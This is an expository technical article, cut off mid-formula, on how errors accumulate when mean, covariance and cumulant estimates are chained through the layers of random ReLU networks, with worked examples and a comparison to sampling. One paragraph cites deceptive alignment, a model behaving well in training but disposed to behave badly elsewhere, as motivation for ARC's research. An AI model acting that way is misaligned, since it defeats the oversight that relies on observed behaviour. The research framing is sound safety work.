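# How errors compound when heuristic estimates are chained through the layers of a deep network

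## Estimating a network's average output one layer at a time

A neural network takes a list of numbers, passes it through a series of layers that each perform a simple step, and returns another list of numbers. If the inputs are drawn at random from a known distribution, the outputs also vary at random, and each output has an average. That average depends only on the input distribution and the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). In principle, we can calculate it without running the network, just as we can calculate the average total of two dice without rolling them.

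For most networks, calculating the average output exactly would take far too long, but estimating it is feasible. One describes the input distribution with a few summary statistics, then approximates how each layer in turn changes them. Each layer's estimated output is the next layer's input, so an error in an early layer affects the estimates for every later one.

The usual test case is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest kind of network. It has L hidden layers of n neurons each, where L is the depth and n is the width. Each layer multiplies the vector x from the layer below by a matrix of weights W, which gives every neuron a weighted sum of all the incoming numbers. These sums, y = Wx, are called pre-activations. The layer then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum separately. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(y) = max(y, 0), which leaves positive numbers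 unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The results, called activations, are the input to the next layer. The network's output is the last hidden layer's activations multiplied by one more matrix, with no ReLU.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) state a simple version of the task in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The estimator receives the weights of one particular MLP and must return the average of each output when the inputs are n independent standard Gaussian numbers.

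### Averages over inputs and averages over weights

In this task the weights stay fixed and the input varies, whereas much of the theory of wide networks fixes an input and averages over random draws of the weights. Physicists call an average for one fixed set of weights "quenched" and an average over the weights "annealed", and the two can be very different.

Suppose the weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n. This is He initialisation, which stops the signals in a ReLU network from growing or shrinking exponentially with depth. For any fixed input, the average of an output over the weights (the annealed average) is exactly zero, because each weight in the last matrix is as likely to be positive as negative. The quantity to estimate is the average over inputs for fixed weights. With a single wide hidden layer, this average has a standard deviation of about 0.8 across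 draws of the weights. That is substantial compared with the output's standard deviation of about 1.2 as the input varies, and the annealed average does not help estimate it.

Random weights still matter because the theory of random networks gives the typical size of the correlations that chained estimates must account for. Wu and colleagues also use random networks to score estimators. They run an estimator separately on each network, compare its estimate with that network's true average output, and only then average the squared errors across networks.

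### Sampling, and why one might want something else

The obvious method is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs N random inputs through the network and averages the outputs. Its mean squared error is the variance of a single run's output divided by N. Wu and colleagues divide every method's squared error by that variance, so sampling with N runs scores exactly 1/N, or 0.01 for a hundred runs.

Sampling is a hard baseline to beat. The 1/N rate holds whatever the shape of the activations' distribution and however strongly the neurons are correlated, because sampling requires no assumptions about either. The rate also doesn't get worse as the network gets deeper. But sampling is slow at high precision, since each further decimal digit requires a hundred times as many runs.

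Sampling also fails on rare events, which is why the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation working on the safety of advanced AI, has taken up the problem. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million test runs will almost certainly miss it. Ordinary training has the same weakness, since it also learns from samples. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a dangerous event that never occurs during training, so the finished model does not account for it. ARC is more worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well on every training input but remains disposed to behave badly on others. An estimate computed from the weights can be made without first observing the bad behaviour.

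Eric (2025), in *ARC progress update*, considers a catastrophe that requires three conditions at once, each of which holds on one input in a million. If the structure of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three conditions separately takes on the order of a million samples, while observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. Multiplying the three probabilities is what saves the samples, but it also introduces the risk of error. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

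### The presumption of independence

Multiplying those probabilities is one use of a general rule. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) state that, by default, with no information about how X and Y are related, one estimates E[XY] as E[X]E[Y], where E[X] is the average, or expected value, of X, and revises the estimate if a reason to do so turns up. They do not claim to have invented the rule, which mathematicians use constantly and Terence Tao had spelled out a decade earlier.

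The leading example comes from number theory. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N. No one knows how to prove how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but the presumption of independence gives an estimated probability of 1/(ln N)². This estimate can then be corrected. If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, all the known corrections of this sort raise the original estimate by about 30 per cent, and the result appears to agree with actual counts.

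However, the first step also gives 1/(ln N)² for x and x + 1, which is absurd because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. The good estimate and the terrible one come from the same arithmetic, and they differ in accuracy only because of a correlation that the first step ignores.

A chain applies the rule many times in a row. Christiano and colleagues work gate by gate through a small logic circuit with three random input bits, treating the inputs to each gate as independent. The final gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier AND gates does. They estimate that each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8, so their estimate for the final gate is (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 0.47. The true probability is 2/8. The estimate is nearly twice that because the two AND gates share an input and mostly agree, which the independence assumption leaves out.

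### Mean propagation and covariance propagation

For an MLP the procedure runs as follows. Suppose the activations arriving at a layer have mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. (The entry of Σ in row i and column j is the covariance of neurons i and j, and the diagonal holds the variances.) After multiplication by the weights, the pre-activations have

mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ.

If the input mean μ and covariance Σ are correct, this linear step gives the exact output mean and covariance, whether or not the distribution is Gaussian.

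The ReLU is where guessing starts. Two distributions can share a mean and a variance and still have different averages once a ReLU has removed their negative parts. To proceed one needs a closure, a rule that supplies the missing shape, and the usual closure treats the pre-activations as Gaussian. For one neuron whose pre-activation Y is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ (μ and σ now being single numbers), the average after the ReLU is

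E[ReLU(Y)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ).

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below t. The formula behaves as one would hope. If μ is far above zero, the ReLU almost never acts and the answer is close to μ. If μ is far below zero, the answer is close to 0. At μ = 0 it is 0.399σ. A companion formula gives the average square,

E[ReLU(Y)²] = (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ),

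and subtracting the square of the mean leaves the variance.

Mean propagation is the chain that takes the least compute. Christiano and colleagues use the name for a procedure that carries only the means. The ReLU formula also needs a σ, so Wu and colleagues' version carries one extra number per layer, the average variance of its neurons. To get the variance of a pre-activation, it multiplies that number by the sum of the squares of the weights coming into the neuron. This would be correct if the neurons were uncorrelated and had equal variances, so the method again relies on the presumption of independence, this time for every pair of neurons in the layer.

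Covariance propagation drops that presumption and carries the whole matrix Σ. It therefore needs to know what a ReLU does to the covariance between two neurons. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, derived an exact answer for Gaussian pre-activations, in the form of an infinite series. For two neurons with correlation ρ, it begins

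Cov = ρσ₁σ₂Φ(μ₁/σ₁)Φ(μ₂/σ₂) + ½ρ²σ₁σ₂φ(μ₁/σ₁)φ(μ₂/σ₂) + …

Φ(μ/σ) is the probability that a neuron's pre-activation is positive, so in the leading term the ReLU multiplies the covariance of two neurons by the product of their probabilities of being active. Wu and colleagues keep only this term for pairs of distinct neurons. In a wide random network, the covariance between two neurons is typically of order 1/√n, so the later terms, which involve its higher powers, contribute little.

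Several arguments support treating the pre-activations as Gaussian, though none is a proof. Each pre-activation is a sum of many terms, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian shape when the terms are not too dependent on one another. The Gaussian also has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so using it assumes the least additional information. Christiano and colleagues argue more modestly that if the true distribution is not Gaussian, it is unclear whether the difference should raise or lower the estimate.

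### A layer with two neurons

In a small enough network, we can compare the chained estimate with the exact average. One example has a single standard Gaussian input x and a first layer with weights 1 and −1. The pre-activations are x and −x, and the activations are z₁ = ReLU(x) and z₂ = ReLU(−x), one of which is always zero. The second layer computes u₁ = z₁ − z₂ and u₂ = z₁ + z₂, then applies a ReLU to each. Since u₁ = x and u₂ = |x|, the exact averages after the second ReLU are 0.399 and 0.798.

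Both chains are exact in the first layer. The pre-activations are exactly Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so z₁ and z₂ each have mean 0.399, average square 0.5 and variance 0.341. The first layer is also exact for any other MLP with Gaussian inputs, because weighted sums of independent Gaussians are Gaussian. The estimated mean output of a network with only one hidden layer therefore has no error.

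At the second layer, both chains get the means of u₁ and u₂ right, at 0 and 0.798, but they differ on the variances. Mean propagation adds the variances of z₁ and z₂ as if the two were uncorrelated, and gets 0.682 for both u₁ and u₂. But z₁ and z₂ are never positive together, so E[z₁z₂] = 0 and their covariance is −0.399², or −0.159. (One term of the series gives −0.250, and two terms give −0.170.) Covariance propagation with the full series gives the correct variances, 1 for u₁ and 0.363 for u₂. Putting each chain's means and variances into the ReLU formula gives the following estimates.

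| | Average of ReLU(u₁) | Average of ReLU(u₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.399 | 0.798 |
| Mean propagation | 0.329 | 0.871 |
| Covariance propagation | 0.399 | 0.824 |

Mean propagation is 17 per cent too low for u₁ and 9 per cent too high for u₂, because it neglects one covariance. Covariance propagation is exact for u₁, which is Gaussian, but 3 per cent too high for u₂. The formula treats u₂ as a Gaussian with mean 0.798 and variance 0.363, which would be negative 9 per cent of the time, and it raises the average to account for the ReLU setting those negative values to zero. The real u₂ is never negative, so the ReLU doesn't change it.

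This example is extreme, since a wide random network is unlikely to contain two neurons that are perfect opposites. But it shows that the direction of the error is sometimes predictable, because the Gaussian closure's estimate is too high for any pre-activation that cannot go below zero. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), which builds on the work of Christiano and colleagues, requires that a good heuristic estimator be unable to predict its own errors. This matters when estimates are chained, because errors in the same direction at every layer cannot cancel.

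### Higher cumulants

The remaining error in u₂ comes from its lopsided shape, which a mean and a variance cannot express. Cumulants can. They are a sequence of statistics that starts with the mean (order one) and the covariance (order two) and continues with

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X]

at order three, and so on upwards. Each one measures the part of a joint average that the lower orders leave unexplained. For a Gaussian, every cumulant of order three or higher is zero. Treating a distribution as Gaussian therefore amounts to setting those cumulants to zero, and Christiano and colleagues read this as the natural extension of the presumption of independence: presume that there is no three-way interaction until there is a reason to think otherwise.

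Cumulant propagation carries all cumulants up to some order K from layer to layer and sets most of the others to zero. Mean propagation is K = 1 and covariance propagation is K = 2. At K = 3, the method would also track the skew of u₂ through its third cumulant, which is 0.218. The main correction to the ReLU average is one sixth of that cumulant multiplied by the third derivative of the Gaussian formula with respect to μ. This correction of −0.022 moves the estimate from 0.824 to 0.802, closer to the true value of 0.798.

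The number of values to track grows quickly with each order. At width 256 there are 256 means, about 65,000 entries in the covariance matrix and almost 17 million third-order cumulants, although symmetry makes many of these duplicates. Each added order removes one false assumption, but the method still treats all higher cumulants as zero, which can produce impossible estimates. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a variable with variance 1 and a large fourth cumulant. Setting its untracked sixth cumulant to zero gives a negative estimate for the average of a certain squared quantity.

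### Adding layers

Every such chain therefore makes a false assumption at each ReLU after the first. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by a researcher at ARC, acknowledges that the organisation's estimates typically come from chaining many heuristic assumptions. In the example above, the estimate for a third layer would use 0.824 as though it were correct and introduce a new error, and both errors would carry forward. The third layer might enlarge or shrink the inherited error, and the new error might add to it or offset it.

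Wu and colleagues prove that in wide random networks, a version of cumulant propagation needs less computation than sampling for the same accuracy, but their proof holds the depth fixed while the width grows. Sampling's score is 1/N at any depth, so whether chained estimates can still outperform it in a deep network depends on how their error changes as layers are added.

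## Where the error in a single layer comes from

Even when a layer's input statistics are exact, the estimated output statistics are usually wrong, for three reasons. Methods that assume neurons are independent drop the covariances between them. Methods that assume a Gaussian distribution drop the skew and all higher cumulants. And many methods calculate covariances from an infinite series but keep only the first few terms to save computation.

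All three can occur in the two-neuron network above. The covariance propagation estimates given there used the full series. With the leading term alone, the estimate for u₁ rises from 0.399, which is exact, to 0.434, but the estimate for u₂ improves from 0.824 to 0.803 (the true value is 0.798). Cutting the series makes the variance of u₂ too small, which happens to offset most of the error from the Gaussian assumption. An estimate can therefore be close to the true value even when some of the approximations behind it are poor.

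### Covariances dropped by assuming independence

Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, give an example in which the independence assumption fails badly in one step. A standard Gaussian input X feeds m hidden neurons, each of which copies it, and the output is the average of the copies. The network is linear, so every distribution in it is exactly Gaussian. The output equals X, so it has variance 1.

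Mean-field propagation carries a mean and a variance for each neuron and treats the neurons as independent. If an output averages m copies of the same neuron, whose value is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the output's true variance is also 1, but mean-field propagation estimates it as 1/m. With a hundred copies, the estimate is a hundred times too small. If a ReLU came next, the estimated mean after it would be 0.04 instead of 0.40.

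A wide random network is unlikely to contain exact copies, but weak correlations can also cause a large error because there are so many of them. A layer of n neurons has n variances and n(n − 1) off-diagonal covariances. Consider the average of 256 neurons, each with variance 1, where every pair has a correlation of 1/√256, or 1/16. Assuming independence gives a variance of 1/256, or 0.0039, for the average. The covariances add 65,280 × (1/16) / 256², or 0.0623, so the true variance is 0.0662, about 17 times the estimate. For n neurons with pairwise correlations of 1/√n, the ratio is 1 + (n − 1)/√n, or roughly √n, so the estimate gets worse as the layer widens even though each correlation gets weaker.

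An average gives every neuron the same positive weight, which is close to the worst case. With random weights, each covariance is multiplied by the product of two weights, which is as likely to be negative as positive, so most of the contributions cancel. If the same 256 neurons have weights of 1/16 with random signs, leaving out the covariances gives a variance of 1, with a root-mean-square error of about 0.09. When μ = 0, the average after a ReLU is 0.399σ, so a 9 per cent error in the variance causes an error of about 4 per cent in that average.

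The squared error in this example shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the same rate that Wu and colleagues find for mean propagation in wide random networks. They acknowledge that tracking each neuron's variance would be more accurate than using the layer's average, but the average fits their general method for higher cumulants.

### Skew and higher cumulants dropped by assuming a Gaussian

Covariance propagation keeps the covariances, so its remaining error comes from the shape of the distribution and from truncating any series it uses. The first hidden layer has no error from shape, but its ReLU makes the distribution non-Gaussian. If a pre-activation is Gaussian with mean 0, half of its values become exactly zero and the rest form a one-sided tail. The skewness, which is the third cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation, rises from 0 to 1.64.

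The second layer's weighted sums partly undo this. If the n activations were independent and had equal weights, the skewness of their sum would be 1.64/√n, or about 0.10 at width 256. Random weights of both signs reduce the skewness further, because positive and negative skews cancel. For random networks with polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that the third and fourth cumulants of a single pre-activation are at most of order 1/n. The pre-activations therefore become closer to Gaussian as the network gets wider, but are not exactly Gaussian at any finite width.

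Nica and Ortmann (2025), in *A Gaussian integral formula for the Hermite polynomials*, calculate the leading correction for a sum of n ReLU outputs with random Gaussian weights, scaled to have variance 1. They average over the weights as well as the inputs, which makes the distribution symmetric and removes the skew. (With fixed weights, some skew would remain.) The correction then comes from the fourth cumulant, which is 15 for each term of the sum before scaling. It multiplies the bell curve by

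1 + (15/24n)(x⁴ − 6x² + 3).

At width 256, this raises the density at the centre by 0.7 per cent and lowers the average after a ReLU by about 0.2 per cent. But it raises the density by about 40 per cent at four standard deviations from the centre. The Gaussian assumption is therefore much safer for estimating an average than for estimating the probability of a rare event.

Kuang and Lin use an extreme case of this to show the limits of their method. They derive closed formulas for the mean and covariance of a layer's outputs when its inputs are Gaussian. The formulas cover several activation functions, including ReLU, and layers with residual connections. The method doesn't assume independence or truncate a series, so only the Gaussian assumption can cause an error. In their example, a hidden neuron outputs 2 if a standard Gaussian input is positive and 0 otherwise. The next neuron outputs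 a number α if the hidden value exceeds 3, which it never does, so the true output is always 0. But the hidden value has mean 1 and variance 1, and a Gaussian with that mean and variance exceeds 3 about 2.3 per cent of the time. The estimated average is therefore about 0.023α, an error that grows without bound as α increases.

A test by Wu and colleagues suggests that the same problem matters in ordinary random networks. In networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, they replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a small probability. One baseline estimated the mean and variance of each threshold's input by sampling and assumed the input was Gaussian. Using means and variances from cumulant propagation instead of sampling gave similar accuracy. They conclude that most of the baseline's error comes from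 ignoring the third and higher cumulants. Estimates that included the third cumulant were more accurate.

### Approximating the activation function

Even if we assume a Gaussian distribution, we still have to calculate how the activation function changes it. Two older methods approximate this step, and Kuang and Lin give counterexamples to both.

Linear propagation replaces the activation function with its tangent at the mean of the input. For example, suppose the network computes sin(X), where X is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ². The tangent to the sine curve at 0 is the line y = x, so the estimated output variance is σ². The true variance is (1 − e^(−2σ²))/2, which never exceeds ½. At σ = 0.1, the two agree to within about 1 per cent. At σ = 3, the estimate is 9, while the true variance is about 0.5.

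Unscented propagation evaluates the function at a few chosen inputs and calculates the output's mean and variance from the results. For a standard Gaussian X, the chosen inputs might be −α, 0 and α, where α is now the spacing between them. The function sin(πX/α) is zero at all three, so the method gives a mean and variance of zero. With α = √3, the true variance is 0.499.

Both methods are designed for inputs that vary little. Kuang and Lin measure error by a distance between the true output distribution and its Gaussian approximation. They prove that, for smooth functions, as the input's standard deviation shrinks, the error of linear propagation generally falls as the square of the standard deviation, while the error of a Gaussian with the correct mean and covariance falls as the fourth power. Halving the standard deviation thus divides the first error by about 4 and the second by about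 16.

A random ReLU network is far from this regime. In the networks that Wu and colleagues use, first-layer pre-activations have mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. The mean is at the ReLU's corner, where the function has no tangent.

### The covariance series

A better approach is to average over the whole Gaussian instead of relying on the function's behaviour at one point. The tool for this is the Hermite expansion. Hermite polynomials are a sequence that begins

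He₀(t) = 1, He₁(t) = t, He₂(t) = t² − 1, He₃(t) = t³ − 3t.

When t is a standard Gaussian number, any two different polynomials in the sequence are uncorrelated. If Y is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, we can write an activation function g as

g(Y) = Σ (1/k!) cₖ σᵏ Heₖ((Y − μ)/σ), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The Hermite coefficient of order k, cₖ, is the kth derivative of the average E[g(Y)] with respect to μ. For a ReLU, c₀ is the average itself, c₁ = Φ(μ/σ) and c₂ = φ(μ/σ)/σ. The coefficients are well defined even when the mean is at the ReLU's corner, because averaging over the Gaussian smooths the corner.

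The expansion turns the covariance formula of Wright and colleagues into a compact sum. For two jointly Gaussian pre-activations Yᵢ and Yⱼ,

Cov(g(Yᵢ), g(Yⱼ)) = Σ (1/k!) cₖ(i) cₖ(j) Cov(Yᵢ, Yⱼ)ᵏ, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

where cₖ(i) is the coefficient for neuron i. Only products of equal order appear because, for two standard Gaussian numbers with correlation ρ, the average of Heₖ(s)Heₗ(t) is zero unless k = l, in which case it is k!ρᵏ.

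The error from truncating the series depends on the size of the covariance. The table below gives the result for two ReLU neurons whose pre-activations have mean 0 and variance 1. The last row also describes a neuron paired with itself, since the covariance is then the variance.

| Correlation before the ReLU | True covariance after it | First term only | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.0159 | 0.0156 | 2% |
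| 1/2 | 0.145 | 0.125 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.250 | 27% |

Wright and colleagues tested the middle case numerically, setting the correlation to 0.5 and varying both means from −5 to 5. The largest error was 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four. The 0.020 error is the gap in the table's middle row, where both means are zero.

In a random network of large width n, the covariances between different neurons are about 1/√n, so each term of the series for these off-diagonal entries is smaller than the one before by a factor of about √n. But a neuron's variance does not shrink with width, so the terms on the diagonal don't either. Keeping only the first term misses 27 per cent of the variance in the table's last row, whether the layer has 10 neurons or 10,000.

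The next weighted sum makes the contrast between missing covariances and missing variance greater. Suppose all 256 neurons in a layer match the table, with a correlation of 1/16 between every pair, and the next weights have variance 2/n. Each missing covariance is multiplied by two different weights, so its sign in the sum is random and most of the missing amounts cancel, typically leaving an error of about 0.0009 in the next pre-activation's variance. Each missing piece of a variance is multiplied by a squared weight, which is always positive, so these pieces accumulate to about 0.18, roughly 200 times as much.

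On the diagonal, too, the error has a fixed direction: leaving terms out of the series can only make the variance too low, and it does so for every neuron in every layer. This is because when i = j, each term contains the square of a coefficient and a power of a variance, so no term can be negative.

Wu and colleagues' single term is a reasonable simplification for off-diagonal covariances in a wide random network, where they expect that exact formulas such as Kuang and Lin's would barely improve the result. But the argument depends on weak correlations. In the two-neuron network, the correlation was −1, and the single term overstated the size of the covariance by more than half.

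### Power cumulants and an extra trace

Wu and colleagues correct the diagonal using the fact that the variance of an activation is E[g(Y)²] − E[g(Y)]². They expand g² directly instead of expanding g and squaring the truncated series. The zeroth-order Hermite coefficient of g² is E[g(Y)²], so this one coefficient replaces the infinite sum. For a ReLU, it is given by the earlier formula for the average square, which is exact when the pre-activation is Gaussian.

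The same problem arises at higher orders whenever a cumulant includes one neuron more than once. The cumulant κ(X₁, X₁, X₂), for example, contains hidden contributions from the variance of neuron 1, which do not shrink with width. It can be rewritten as

κ(X₁, X₁, X₂) = Cov(X₁², X₂) − 2E[X₁]Cov(X₁, X₂).

Both covariances on the right are between different neurons, so truncating their series causes little error. The series for Cov(X₁², X₂) uses the coefficients of g² for neuron 1 and of g for neuron 2. Wu and colleagues use the term "power cumulants" for cumulants of powers of distinct neurons, such as this one.

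They make a second adjustment when K, the highest order of cumulant that the method carries in full, is odd. They do this because of the sizes of the cumulants. For random networks with polynomial activation functions, they prove that a pre-activation cumulant is typically no larger than the following.

| Order | Every neuron appears an even number of times | All other cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 |
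| 2 | 1 (variances) | 1/√n (covariances) |
| 3 | none | 1/n |
| 4 | 1/n | 1/n^1.5 |

To reach a mean squared error of order 1/nᴷ, a method can ignore only cumulants no larger than about 1/n^(K/2). At K = 1 this limit is 1/√n, so the method can ignore covariances but not variances. At K = 2 the limit is 1/n, so it can ignore all cumulants of order three and above. At K = 3 the limit is 1/n^1.5, and the fourth-order cumulants in the middle column are too large to ignore.

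For odd K, the method therefore needs just one number from order K + 1, the full trace, which is the sum of the cumulants whose indices come in matching pairs. For K = 1, this is the sum of all the variances in the layer, and dividing it by n gives the average variance that mean propagation carries. The sum is enough because each neuron in the next layer adds up these variances, multiplied by its own squared weights, and in a wide layer with random weights this total is almost the same for every neuron.

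### What happens without the two adjustments

Wu and colleagues tested whether the adjustments are necessary by comparing errors with and without them in random ReLU networks with four hidden layers and widths up to 256. With both adjustments, the mean squared error fell roughly as 1/nᴷ once the network was wide enough, but without them it stopped falling as width increased, as their analysis had predicted. The result also supports the theory beyond what they proved, since their proofs cover polynomial activation functions and ReLU is not a polynomial.

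Although the ablation removes both adjustments together, the two lowest orders show the effect of each one separately. At K = 1 the method tracks only means, so power cumulants make no difference and the ablation removes just the trace. The method then assumes that every pre-activation has variance 1. In the first layer the true variance is about 2, so the estimated average after the ReLU is 0.40 instead of 0.56. At K = 2 there is no extra trace to remove, and the ablation affects only the variances. The method then calculates them from the first term of the series, which makes them 27 per cent too low after the first ReLU, and adding neurons does not correct this error or the one at K = 1.

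At width 256, with between 2 and 12 hidden layers, the ablated method did much worse than the full one and was no longer competitive with sampling. The 1/nᴷ rate applies only to wide networks, and Wu and colleagues found that in narrow ones, increasing K could make the estimate worse even with the adjustments.

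## When errors add up and when they multiply

The final error of a chain depends on how large each layer's new error is and on what the later layers do to it.

### The error recursion

Let sₗ be the true statistics of layer l's activations (their means, and whatever higher cumulants the method carries) and let ŝₗ be the chain's estimate of them. Let Cₗ be the calculation that the chain performs at layer l, so that ŝₗ = Cₗ(ŝₗ₋₁). The error is eₗ = ŝₗ − sₗ. Adding and subtracting Cₗ(sₗ₋₁), the result that the calculation would give with exact inputs, splits this error into two brackets:

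eₗ = [Cₗ(ŝₗ₋₁) − Cₗ(sₗ₋₁)] + [Cₗ(sₗ₋₁) − sₗ].

The right-hand bracket is the per-layer error, dₗ. The left-hand bracket is the inherited error after it has passed through the layer. If the inherited error is small, the left-hand bracket is approximately a matrix Gₗ times eₗ₋₁, so

eₗ ≈ Gₗeₗ₋₁ + dₗ.

Each entry of the gain matrix Gₗ is the derivative of one output statistic with respect to one input statistic. For a ReLU whose pre-activation is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the derivative of the average output is Φ(μ/σ) with respect to μ and φ(μ/σ)/(2σ) with respect to σ².

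These factors differ from the network's own sensitivity to noise. In *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*, Labatie (2018) tracked how a little noise on an input passes through the layers. For one input, a ReLU multiplies the noise in a neuron by 1 if the neuron is active and by 0 if it is not. A chain of estimates describes all the inputs at once, so it multiplies an error in the mean by Φ(μ/σ), the proportion of inputs on which the neuron is active.

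We can check the recursion on the two-neuron network from earlier. Its second-layer output, ReLU(u₂), equals |x|, which has a true mean of 0.798 and variance of 0.363. Covariance propagation with the full series estimates a mean of 0.824 and a variance of 0.308. We then add a third layer with one neuron, which takes this output with weight 1 and applies another ReLU. Since |x| is never negative, this ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the true mean is still 0.798.

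The third layer's closure would again return 0.824 if its inputs were exact, so its new error is 0.026. It also inherits an error of 0.026 in the mean, which it multiplies by 0.907 to give 0.024, and an error of −0.055 in the variance, which it multiplies by 0.138 to give −0.008. The three contributions add up to 0.042. Running the chain gives an estimate of 0.841, which is 0.043 too high, so the first-order approximation is accurate here. A fourth layer of the same kind raises the estimate to 0.853. The true average stopped changing at the second layer, but the estimate keeps rising because every closure adds an error in the same direction.

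Applying the recursion repeatedly gives, for three layers,

e₃ ≈ d₃ + G₃d₂ + G₃G₂d₁.

At any depth, the total error is a sum with one term for each layer, and each term is that layer's new error multiplied by the gain matrices of all later layers.

### Thirty-two layers

Most of the possible behaviour appears even when the gain is a single number g and every layer adds the same error d. After L layers the total is then

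d(1 + g + g² + … + g^(L−1)).

If each of L = 32 layers adds an error of d = 0.001 and the gain is 1, the errors add up to 0.032. With a gain of 0.9, earlier errors shrink at each layer and the total is about 0.0097. It can never exceed 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.01, however deep the network is. With a gain of 1.1, the total is about 0.20.

These totals assume that the errors are coherent, meaning that they have the same sign in every layer. If each error is instead equally likely to be +0.001 or −0.001, independently of the others, the errors mostly cancel. The total then averages zero, and at gain 1 its typical size (the root mean square) is 0.001 × √32, or about 0.0057.

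| Gain | Coherent, 32 layers | Coherent, 64 layers | Random signs, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0097 | 0.0100 | 0.0023 |
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.064 | 0.0057 |
| 1.1 | 0.20 | 4.4 | 0.046 |

Doubling the depth barely changes the total error at gain 0.9 but makes it about 22 times larger at gain 1.1. If the quantity being estimated is around 1, an error of 4.4 is far too large for a first-order approximation, so that entry shows only that the chain has failed. Random signs reduce the total error at every gain, but it still grows with depth when the gain is above 1.

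The gain also determines which layers contribute most to the error. At gain 1.1, the first eight layers contribute 56 per cent of the coherent total, because at least 24 later layers have enlarged their errors. At gain 0.9, the last eight layers contribute 59 per cent. If only a few layers can receive extra computation, they should therefore be near the input at gain 1.1 and near the output at gain 0.9.

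### Random and coherent errors

Estimators are usually scored by squared error. At gain 1, the expected squared total error is Ld² if the signs are random, which grows in proportion to depth, and L²d² if the errors are coherent. At 32 layers, coherence makes the squared error 32 times larger.

Real errors probably have both a fixed part and a random part. Suppose that in each layer the fixed part is 0.0002 and the random part has a standard deviation of 0.001. In a single layer, the fixed part supplies only 4 per cent of the expected squared error and would be hard to detect. Over L layers, its contribution grows with L² while the random part's grows with L, so by 32 layers the fixed part supplies more than half of the expected squared error, 56 per cent.

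Wu and colleagues conjecture, from a heuristic analysis, that the variance-normalised error of cumulant propagation is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. In their tests at width 256, with up to 12 hidden layers, the error grew roughly as Lᴷ. This matches the rate that errors with random signs would produce for mean propagation (K = 1) and that coherent errors would produce for covariance propagation (K = 2). But the exponent alone doesn't identify the mechanism, because at K = 3 the error grows roughly as L³, which is faster than equal errors can accumulate at gain 1 even if they are perfectly coherent. Either the per-layer errors grow with depth or the gain is above 1 for some of the statistics.

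### Relative errors

So far each layer has added a fixed amount. Some errors are instead proportional to the quantity being estimated, and these multiply.

If we double all the inputs to a ReLU layer without bias terms, its outputs double. Doubling both μ and σ also doubles the average given by the Gaussian formula. So if the chain's means and standard deviations are all 1 per cent too high at one layer, and no later layer introduces a new error, they stay 1 per cent too high at every later layer. If each layer introduces a relative error r, the estimate after L layers is the true value times (1 + r)^L.

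If each of L layers overestimates by a fraction r, the final estimate is (1 + r)^L times the true value. For small r this is approximately e^(rL), so adding the errors is a reasonable approximation as long as rL is well below 1. With 32 layers and r = 1 per cent, the estimate is 37 per cent too high, compared with 32 per cent if the errors added. With r = 10 per cent, it is 21 times the true value, whereas addition would give 4.2 times.

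Relative errors also cancel less completely. If 16 layers each raise the estimate by 10 per cent and 16 each lower it by 10 per cent, the final estimate is (1.1 × 0.9)¹⁶ ≈ 0.85 times the true value, or 15 per cent too low, regardless of the order of the layers.

### Solving differential equations step by step

Numerical analysts have long studied recursions like this one, because the standard methods for solving differential equations on a computer are also chains. Suppose a quantity y changes over time at a rate f(y). Euler's method, the simplest solver, advances in steps of length h and at each step replaces y with y + hf(y). The local error is the error of one step that starts from the exact value, so it corresponds to the per-layer error. The global error is the error in the final value, after the solver has used each approximate value as the start of the next step.

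If f(y) = y, starting from y = 1 and ending at time 1, the exact answer is e, or 2.718. With h = 0.1, each step multiplies y by 1.1, and ten steps give 2.594, which is 0.125 too low. With h = 0.05, twenty steps give 2.653, which is 0.065 too low, so halving the step roughly halved the error.

In this example every local error has the same sign, because the true curve bends upwards and Euler's straight steps always fall below it. Halving the step still makes the method more accurate, because it divides each local error by about four and only doubles the number of errors.

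The gains do not spoil this, as a result called the discrete Gronwall inequality shows. If each step multiplies the inherited error by at most 1 + hλ and adds at most δ, then after N steps the error is at most

δ[(1 + hλ)^N − 1]/(hλ) ≤ δ(e^(λT) − 1)/(hλ),

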